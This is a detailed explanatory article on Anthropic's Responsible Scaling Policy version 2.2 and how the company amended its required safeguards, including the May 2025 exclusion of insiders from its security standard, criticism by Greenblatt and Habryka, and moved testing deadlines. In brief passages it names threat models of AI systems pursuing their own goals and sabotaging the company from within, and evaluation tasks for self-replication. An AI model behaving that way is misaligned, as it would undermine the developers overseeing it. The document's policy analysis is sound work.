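# When AI Developers Change Their Required Safeguards Instead of Meeting Them on Time

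## What a safety framework requires when safeguards are not ready

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states which protections it will have in place once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help an amateur build a biological weapon. The idea comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which proposed it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took METR's advice and adopted its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the general proposal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE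 Act and the EU AI Act.

A model can become dangerous before engineers finish building its safeguards. The developer can then hold the model back, use temporary safeguards, proceed in violation of its own rule, or change the rule. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its security standard to a model, it removed some of its own employees from the list of potential thieves that the standard had to stop. Whether such a change corrects a bad requirement or evades a good one depends partly on what the requirement was. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect in May 2025 and stayed in force until February 2026, is detailed enough to serve as a worked example.

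### Thresholds, safeguards and a deadline with no date

Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the original design as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer names in advance. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

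The "then" is a set of required safeguards, which Anthropic groups into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It modelled these loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Until October 2024 the term also described models, as in "ASL-3 model", but since then it has meant only the safeguards. ASL-2 was the default in version 2.2, and the security part of it aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers.

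ASL-3 requires much more and has two parts. The Deployment Standard requires defences that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model through Anthropic's products. The Security Standard covers theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Anthropic therefore had to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff.

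Crossing a threshold did not always require both parts. The AI R&D-4 threshold applied to a model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. It required the Security Standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections for two higher thresholds, but had not yet written down what most of those protections would be.

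The safeguards had no calendar deadline; they were due once Anthropic could no longer show that a model had not reached the threshold. The company was to run a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of better fine-tuning and prompting techniques had accumulated. It hoped to reach a decision within about a month. If the assessment failed to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a possibly long period in which it could neither demonstrate that models were near the threshold nor rule it out.

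A deadline of this kind is hard to plan for because the engineers who build the safeguards don't know the date in advance, and one unusually successful training run can bring it forward by months. The developer also has considerable control over the deadline. Anthropic chose what to train and when. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was safely below the threshold and, later, on whether the safeguards met the standard. They shared that decision and the reports behind it with the board before going ahead.

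Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published simpler safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal for finding weaknesses in its misuse filters, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company reports that it completed the work on 6 October 2026. Outsiders know when the work was due, though they may still disagree about whether it was good enough.

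### What version 2.2 prescribed for a shortfall

If a model needed ASL-3 protection and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, Version 2.2 required the company to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the full safeguards were ready. It also specified how to do this.

Anthropic would first look for interim measures, which could be faster or simpler to put in place than the full standard but had to give the same level of assurance. To prevent misuse, the company might block the model's answers on a dangerous subject, send such questions to a weaker model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might keep the weights on a dedicated, isolated network that met the ASL-3 standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such measures and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,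 an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy. If several options were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted customers least.

If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw a model that it could not protect against misuse and replace it with a less capable one until it met the Deployment Standard. If it could not protect the weights against theft, it would delete them. The policy states that both steps should rarely be necessary, given the interim measures available.

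Anthropic also would not train any model as capable as the one that needed protecting, or more so, until it met the Security Standard. It would track the abilities of new models during pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and pause if one matched that model. Unfinished misuse filters did not trigger this pause. That fits the first version of the policy, which separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as its theft before anyone outside the company can use it (Anthropic, 2023).

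As written, these rules would keep a company from holding an under-protected model for long, but their strictness depends largely on how the company interprets "same level of assurance". Anthropic's own officers judged whether a substitute was equal to the standard, and the policy did not limit how long the company could rely on one.

### How Anthropic could change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent was not required. Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It did not promise a minimum period of notice, and no rule kept it from amending a requirement while a model was approaching the threshold or after test results had come in. METR had proposed somewhat more,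 at least in spirit, writing that a good policy should ensure that changes to it don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

Anthropic has since loosened its publication rule slightly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect. By then, Anthropic had also dropped its unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind.

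A footnote to Version 2.2's rule on amendments adds an escape clause to the ordinary procedure. It applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

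Earlier forms of the clause were narrower. METR's version was meant for a developer that had tried every other way of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A note in that version on how to measure risk also warned that a catastrophic danger from other companies' language models would not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's.

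The conditions of an escape clause constrain only a company that uses it, and Anthropic could lower a requirement without it. Its ordinary amendment procedure was available at any time, for any reason the board accepted. In May 2025, Anthropic used that procedure to exclude some insiders from the threats its safeguards had to cover. It justified the change by explaining which threats it thought mattered, and didn't mention competitors.

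### What the requirement was meant to do

The people who designed these policies intended them to act as a forcing function, even though companies can rewrite them. A forcing function is a requirement or public goal that makes an organisation do work by attaching consequences to not finishing it in time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, says the original aim was that a company that had declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections would try very hard to get them built. In his view, this never relied on ironclad commitments, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself linked to safety and would work to avoid that. Anthropic similarly says it hoped that making safeguards a requirement for launching and training new models would speed up work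 on them inside the company.

Karnofsky adds that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, but Anthropic's early statements gave pausing more importance. The 2023 policy described its main ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints", and the company committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

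The two accounts are compatible, since the prospect of a pause is one more reason to avoid being late. But they differ on what is lost when a company amends a requirement. If staff are motivated mainly by avoiding embarrassment, the company can revise the requirement openly, explain why, and keep most of the pressure on them. If they finish the work because the company would otherwise have to pause, everyone involved has to believe that it would, and relaxing a requirement just before it applies makes that harder to believe.

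### Four ways to respond to a shortfall

A developer whose safeguards are not ready can meet the requirement late, use interim measures, stop, or change the requirement. A hypothetical example shows how these options differ.

Northgate, an imaginary developer, has a framework much like version 2.2. Once Northgate cannot rule out that a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, it must store the weights so that no employee acting alone can copy them. In March, Northgate tests a new model and cannot rule this out. It needs ten more weeks to finish the system that will require a second person's approval for every access to the weights.

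Northgate could release the model in March and finish the approval system in May. It would then meet the requirement late and be in breach of its framework for ten weeks, even if nobody tried to steal anything.

As an interim measure, Northgate could move the weights to an isolated network that two people must unlock together. This would slow research on the model, but it would comply because a lone employee would have no better chance of copying the weights than under the finished system. An arrangement that let one person open the network would not comply, whatever Northgate called it.

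Northgate could also keep the model off the market, delete the weights if it had no equally safe place for them, and train no model as strong until the approval system worked. Developers sometimes hold back for similar reasons. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported in late 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a proactive step toward a higher standard and said that no security incident had prompted it.

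Or the board could meet in February, when the early test results already look bad, and remove lone employees from the list of threats. Northgate could then release the model in March and still comply with its framework.

Whether Northgate amends its framework or is late with its safeguards, a lone employee can copy the weights just as easily on the day of release, but Northgate has a breach to report only if it hasn't amended the framework. The amendment avoids ten weeks of pointless delay if lone employees pose no real danger, but if they do, it removes the breach that would have drawn attention to the gap in safeguards.

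An amendment changes the text, and from that day the developer's conduct is judged against the new wording. In a violation, the developer departs from the existing text. Less visibly, a developer can keep the text but read it differently. Northgate's officers, for example, might decide that the ban on copying doesn't cover the temporary copies engineers make while fixing a fault. Under version 2.2, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. The two people who could propose amendments could therefore also settle what the existing text meant, and a new reading need not appear in the changelog until the next version.

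Anthropic handled violations of its policy differently from amendments to it. Staff could report a suspected violation anonymously, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the board promptly of any that posed a material risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Proposed amendments went to the board for approval.

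Real cases are seldom as clear as Northgate's. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, in which it acknowledged completing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It also called the definition of the interval ambiguous, which makes it less clear that this minor delay was a violation. The new version of the policy clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had also replaced some of the test tasks specified in the policy and, under one reading of an unclear passage, should have updated the policy first. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

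## The exclusion of insiders from Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of people its security standard had to protect against, eight days before it released the first model to which it applied that standard. The dates of the policy versions and of the release are public. Whether Anthropic broke its own rule depends largely on when it concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in the model, and that date is not public.

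Anthropic began preparing earlier in the year. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but saw it improve on test tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

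Version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 31 March. It revised some thresholds and promises about later safety levels but kept the broader wording on insiders. Version 2.2 replaced it on 14 May, and the only change Anthropic listed was to the insider wording. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the May change "a minor revision" to a footnote. The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued that the company had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute, though he gave it credit for publishing and explaining its changes.

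### The two footnotes

Both versions of the standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against theft by several groups, including "internal employees." In a footnote to that phrase, Anthropic specified how far this protection went. The table compares the footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) with its replacement.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March) | Version 2.2 (14 May) |
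|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Whom it excludes | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No definition | Someone without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
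| Sophisticated insider | No definition | Someone who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access |
| When it will improve the controls | During "ASL-4 preparations" | During "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

In March, the standard excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. From May, it excluded insiders who were either under a state's control or sophisticated, even if not highly so.

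The wider exclusion of state-compromised insiders probably made little difference. Elsewhere, both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and gave compromising an insider as an example of their methods. The larger change concerned employees acting for themselves or for someone other than a state. The March version covered an engineer who meant to sell the weights to a criminal gang, but from 14 May the standard excluded him if his job gave him access to the systems that process the weights.

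"Sophisticated" is a misleading word for this group because the definition depends on access, not skill. It classifies a new hire who can request an hour on a machine that runs the model as sophisticated and a veteran security specialist with no such access as basic. Someone who could request access but does not currently have it meets both definitions, although Anthropic presumably meant to treat that person as sophisticated.

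Anthropic did not publish how many employees it had excluded or explain which systems "process" model weights. In its changelog, it referred to a relatively small number of employees who might be able to steal the weights. Greenblatt guessed that the definition might cover everyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

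The employees excluded from the standard still faced controls on their access to the weights. Anyone who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval for temporary permission. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". But after 14 May its policy no longer required it to show that these measures were enough to stop the excluded employees from stealing the weights.

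### Anthropic's reasons and Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic argued in the changelog that neither of the dangers for which it required ASL-3 security called for protection against the insiders it had excluded. One danger, covered by the CBRN-3 threshold, was that novices would use a model to make weapons. Anthropic believed that this danger depended on many people having access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

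Greenblatt replied that people may steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. As models become more valuable, more people have a motive to steal them. A stolen model could then spread widely, and the danger would grow as users learned to get more out of it.

Anthropic argued from the small number of potential thieves, but a single thief who published the weights would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it. A theft is also harder to repair than a jailbreak. Anthropic expected to reinforce its filters against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, but it has no filters on a copy that runs on someone else's computers. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic acknowledged that theft would allow the persistent, unrestricted use on which its weapons scenarios depend.

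Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was the more likely route, since it needs no accomplice inside the company. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters little at CBRN-3. He guessed that current models without any safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he did not think a temporary weakness in Opus 4's security was a very big deal.

Greenblatt was also concerned about outside attackers. The standard still required Anthropic to stop theft by organised cybercrime groups, which often hack an employee and use that person's access. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against these groups without also being protected against its own employees.

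Anthropic's controls partly address this. The company required a second person's approval partly so that a hacker who took over one account would be less likely to reach the weights. It also restricted the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. A large model's weights are very large files, so slowing down the copying gives the company more time to catch a thief. Both measures also hinder a dishonest employee.

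An employee still has advantages over a hacker with a stolen password, such as knowing which requests look routine and having the trust of the colleague who approves them. A company could therefore protect itself well against hacked accounts and remain vulnerable to its own employees. The new standard was consistent, but it relied on controls that were still immature. Anthropic called its restrictions on outgoing data preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

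Greenblatt pointed out another drawback of the change. Security-minded employees can judge their company's defences most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Under the March wording, an employee who found an easy way had grounds for saying that Anthropic was falling short, but under the May wording the same discovery no longer counted as a failure if that employee had access to the relevant systems.

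The other danger arises at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic wrote that the threat at this level involves AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights.

Greenblatt objected more strongly to this reasoning. He argued that such a model could greatly speed up AI research because it would be fast, cheap and better than humans at some narrow tasks. A hostile or less careful developer that obtained it could speed up its own research. When Anthropic added an AI R&D threshold in October 2024, it warned that rapid, unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. That warning supports Greenblatt's objection, since a thief could also help bring about such advances. It is also unclear why Anthropic still required the ASL-3 Security Standard, with its protection against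 criminal gangs and corporate spies, at AI R&D-4 if theft hardly mattered there.

The standard also had to be strong enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and the next threshold, AI R&D-5, where Anthropic planned to require at least ASL-4 security. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it could produce as much AI progress in one year as occurred in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, the product of 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. Two years of such growth in one year would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

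Greenblatt guessed that a model just past AI R&D-4 would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. He feared that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI made research about five times as fast, and that delays in measuring the speedup could postpone the requirement further. Until then, ASL-3 security would have to protect models that states and rival developers had strong reasons to steal. He thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

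Anthropic's argument about AI R&D-4 was the weaker of its two, but by its own account none of its models crossed that threshold while version 2.2 was in force. The threshold in question for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced version 2.2, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, although it was finding that threshold increasingly difficult to rule out.

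### Two understandings of the goal

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on this policy, wrote in February 2026 that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some, he wrote, believed it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, while others believed the company was not trying to stop such employees.

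Karnofsky considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Protecting the weights from people who need them for their work can slow research badly. For example, a colleague might have to inspect every command a researcher runs on the weights, or the company might have to cut its offices off from the internet. He thought that the weaker goal was achievable but not very ambitious, and that Anthropic probably met it even without restricting outgoing data.

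The March footnote fits the stricter goal better. Employees with access to the weights are best placed to steal them, so it is hard to mitigate "most insider risk" while leaving those employees out. The stricter goal also fits a non-binding outline from October 2024, in which Anthropic described removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and testing its defences with simulated insider attacks. But "most" is vague, and an employee who had always worked toward the weaker goal could have regarded the May amendment as a correction to a badly written footnote.

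Karnofsky's account makes it more plausible that Anthropic changed the requirement because it could not meet the stricter version in time. But he did not say who proposed the amendment or when, or whether anyone concluded that the company would otherwise be in breach. He was also writing nine months later, in an essay defending a much larger revision of the policy. The amendment came so close to the release that the timing also suggests this explanation, but it does not confirm it.

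Karnofsky's explanation also differs from the one in Anthropic's May 2025 changelog. Anthropic wrote there that the threats did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, while Karnofsky wrote that full protection against them had been out of reach. Both may be true, and a company could reasonably drop a demanding measure that achieves little. But if feasibility influenced the decision, Anthropic left that out of its published reasons.

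### Whether Anthropic complied with the old wording

Version 2.1 could have required ASL-3 security for Opus 4 before the public release, because its rules applied to storing a model as well as offering it to customers. If Anthropic found before 14 May that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, it had to meet the March wording on insiders until the amendment took effect.

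Anthropic presented the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It wrote in the announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required them and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But in the same announcement, it summarised the policy as requiring stronger protections if it had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Karnofsky later wrote that the company activated the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

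Under the policy, the protections became mandatory once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, even though nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying report gives the date of that conclusion, so several sequences of events remain possible.

| Sequence of events | Would Anthropic have complied with the March wording? |
|---|---|
| It has security that meets the March wording, then cannot rule out CBRN-3, then amends the policy | Yes. It could relax its security only after the amendment. |
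| It amends the policy, then concludes that it cannot rule out CBRN-3 | Yes, formally. The March wording never applied to Opus 4. |
| It cannot rule out CBRN-3, uses equally strong interim measures, then amends the policy | Yes, if the interim measures gave the same assurance against insiders. |
| It cannot rule out CBRN-3, has security that meets only the May wording, then amends the policy | No, unless the gap was short and it acted promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. |

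Greenblatt suspected that when Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4, its security met the May wording but not the earlier one, because he saw no other obvious reason to change the requirement. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have met the earlier wording too, for instance by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or by deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.

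Anthropic would also have complied if it had reached its conclusion after 14 May, but Greenblatt hoped this had not happened. That timing would have left only about a week before the release. He thought it would be especially bad for a company to delay tests until it had relaxed the requirement those tests might trigger.

Even if all the dates were known, there would be room for disagreement. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, who resolved ambiguous passages, could have concluded in April that two-person approval and the other controls already mitigated "most insider risk". Anthropic also had not specified how many days it could take to deal with a shortfall.

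No public evidence establishes that Anthropic failed to meet the March standard. As of 26 May 2026, its page of policy updates included neither a disclosure of noncompliance on this point nor a review that found the company compliant. Anthropic had used the same page in 2024 to disclose even minor lapses, so its silence is some evidence that it did not believe it had broken the rule. But it had promised to publish information about possible violations only "periodically", and if it read an ambiguous requirement in its own favour, it would have seen no violation to disclose.

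The report on the ASL-3 protections does not answer the question, because Anthropic measured its security against version 2.2. Anthropic described more than 100 new controls and said that 5.2% of its employees did security and related work, just above the bottom of the range it had expected to need. The attackers it aimed to stop included basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. Anthropic also wrote that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its original design for the controls, and that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to the controls. It did not say whether any of these improvements or exceptions concerned insiders.

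### Whether data-centre staff are insiders

Six months later, the May footnote led to a dispute about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their data centres for customers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that these companies could steal Claude's weights and that Anthropic's standard required it to stop them.

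The machines that run the model for customers must hold copies of its weights, and a machine is extremely difficult to protect from someone with unlimited physical access to it. Habryka reasoned that a senior executive at one of the three companies could give a team such access, for example by having someone alter the entry logs. Version 2.2 listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic had to be highly protected against.

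He had no direct knowledge of the security at these sites. Because customers could use Claude in many regions, he inferred that the weights were in ordinary data centres. He also thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He thought Anthropic's choice was not especially reckless but conflicted with the policy as written.

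Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and made no exceptions for cloud providers. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. In its May report, Anthropic had said that it required equivalent controls from its partners, including protection against insider threats. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard on 14 May addressed the concern.

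Karnofsky made the same argument in the discussion under Habryka's post. He counted people with authorised access at a data-centre provider as insiders, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He wrote that insiders are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, and that companies have their own reasons to vet insiders and limit how many there are. At this level of capability he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider added appreciably to that risk.

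Habryka had asked five to fifteen people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. The text of version 2.2 also supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definitions of insiders to the words "internal employees", and it justified the exclusion by citing the small number of employees who might be capable of theft. That reasoning does not obviously extend to the staff of other companies.

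They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading included 2,000 to 3,000 people, but the people he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought most of those who met the definition worked at Anthropic.

Part of the disagreement came from the definition, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka was counting people who could walk up to such a machine or log in to it, while Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky guessed that someone who could only log in to the machine would find it quite difficult to take the weights. He said he had asked around and was still not sure why the definition was worded that way.

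Habryka wanted Anthropic to exclude the major cloud providers explicitly, or at least to define "insider" or use another word. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also saw the dispute as further evidence that the policy was too detailed, because it was hard to know in advance which protections would matter.

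## Anthropic's moved deadlines for testing and for defining the next safety level

Version 2.2, which narrowed the insider footnote, was Anthropic's third revision of its policy in seven months. In the two earlier revisions, in October 2024 and March 2025, the company changed how often it had to test its models and dropped a promise to define the level above ASL-3 in advance. It gave a reason for nearly every change, and some of the old rules had worked badly, but the changes also left it with fewer deadlines to meet.

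### The rules Anthropic rewrote in October 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes version 2.0 as a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The same day, the company published a review in which it admitted finishing its latest evaluations three days late.

Anthropic had set the three-month testing interval in 2023 to catch improvements made after training. It wrote in its review that the extra three days had helped its teams with elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without good elicitation, a test underestimates what a determined attacker could do with the model. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

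The review gives this explanation some support. Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models' capabilities as a result. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' safety commitments, doubted this in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), though he agreed that better techniques were unlikely to have shown the models crossing a threshold. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the underestimate had been significant, but that the models were too far below the thresholds for it to matter.

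The new rule allowed more than six months between assessments. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post observed that the old rule set a deadline for finishing a round of tests, while the new one set a deadline for starting it. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months' worth of improvements had accumulated and, if so, begin a full assessment. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company had not defined "routinely". If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, the assessment would start after seven and a half months. He thought six months was fine for the models of the time, but he wanted a commitment clear enough to hold the company to.

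The 2023 policy also required a safety buffer between the test result that triggered a warning and the level of ability that was dangerous. Anthropic tested a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, so a model could become dangerous between tests. To prevent this, the company planned to design its tests to trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 10 units. A model just under 10 gets its next test at just under 40, about a third below the dangerous level. With a threefold buffer, the test would trigger at 20, and a model just under that could be close to 80, past the dangerous level, by its next test.

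Anthropic admitted in its review that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones. Anthropic then dropped the figure from the policy, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. It promised informal estimates of how much further training and better techniques would improve a model's results.

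That is a good reason to stop claiming a sixfold buffer. But Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval, even though the buffer had been the reason to think that interval was safe. In place of the buffer, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, but did not have to, order an early assessment, or limit further training if a model was only just below a threshold.

The third change concerned models that could act on their own. In 2023, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It planned to test for this with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spread itself to badly secured computers, or building a fake version of Anthropic's own service that stole customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and reached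 the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach once it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer make ASL-3 protections mandatory. Anthropic would only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by then. The company explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it studied the threats, and that it now believed such abilities did not require ASL-3.

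This change reduced the required protection more than the other two did, since it turned a requirement into a goal. By Stein-Perlman's account, no model had crossed the old threshold, so the change did not solve an immediate problem for Anthropic. The company added a threshold for automating AI research that still triggered ASL-3 security, but a model had to be far more capable to reach it than to reach the old one.

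### The promise to define ASL-4

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it thought that any description of the protections needed for much more advanced models would soon be out of date. It therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and made what it called an iterative commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on."

In the same document, Anthropic set a more exact deadline: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It explained that before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests, it would describe the dangerous abilities that called for ASL-4 and develop "warning sign" evaluations to detect them. If a model showed the warning signs before the corresponding protections were in place, Anthropic would have to pause training.

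It is less clear whether Anthropic had promised to describe the ASL-4 safeguards by the same date. The detailed passages mention only capabilities and evaluations, and the safeguards had a later deadline. If a model came close to ASL-4 risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. But according to a footnote, "ASL" followed by a number referred primarily to a set of safety measures, so readers could reasonably expect the promise to "define ASL-4" to include the safeguards.

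In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term "ASL" to safeguards so that it could match them to particular capabilities rather than to broad classes of model. Its old promise no longer fitted this terminology. Anthropic wrote instead that it was working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and that it would test any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against these thresholds before deploying it.

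The deadline had therefore already moved from before training to before deployment. Anthropic had also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic explained this general change in the changelog but did not list the change to the ASL-4 promise there.

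Anthropic withdrew what remained of the promise on 31 March 2025. In the changelog to version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it said it had decided "not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed models at the level below. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and add any threshold for which the new safeguards would be insufficient. It would describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it.

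Anthropic's web page of policy updates was less complete. It described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider them, but not the commitment that this one replaced. The page offers a redline, a copy with every change marked, for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1. To find the removal, a reader had to open the policy itself and read the last paragraph of the changelog.

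### What Anthropic had defined by the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 seven weeks after it withdrew the promise. The table shows how fully Anthropic had described the next thresholds and their safeguards by that release.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Required safeguards | Had Anthropic described them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team | Probably the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards | No. It left the details to "a future update". |
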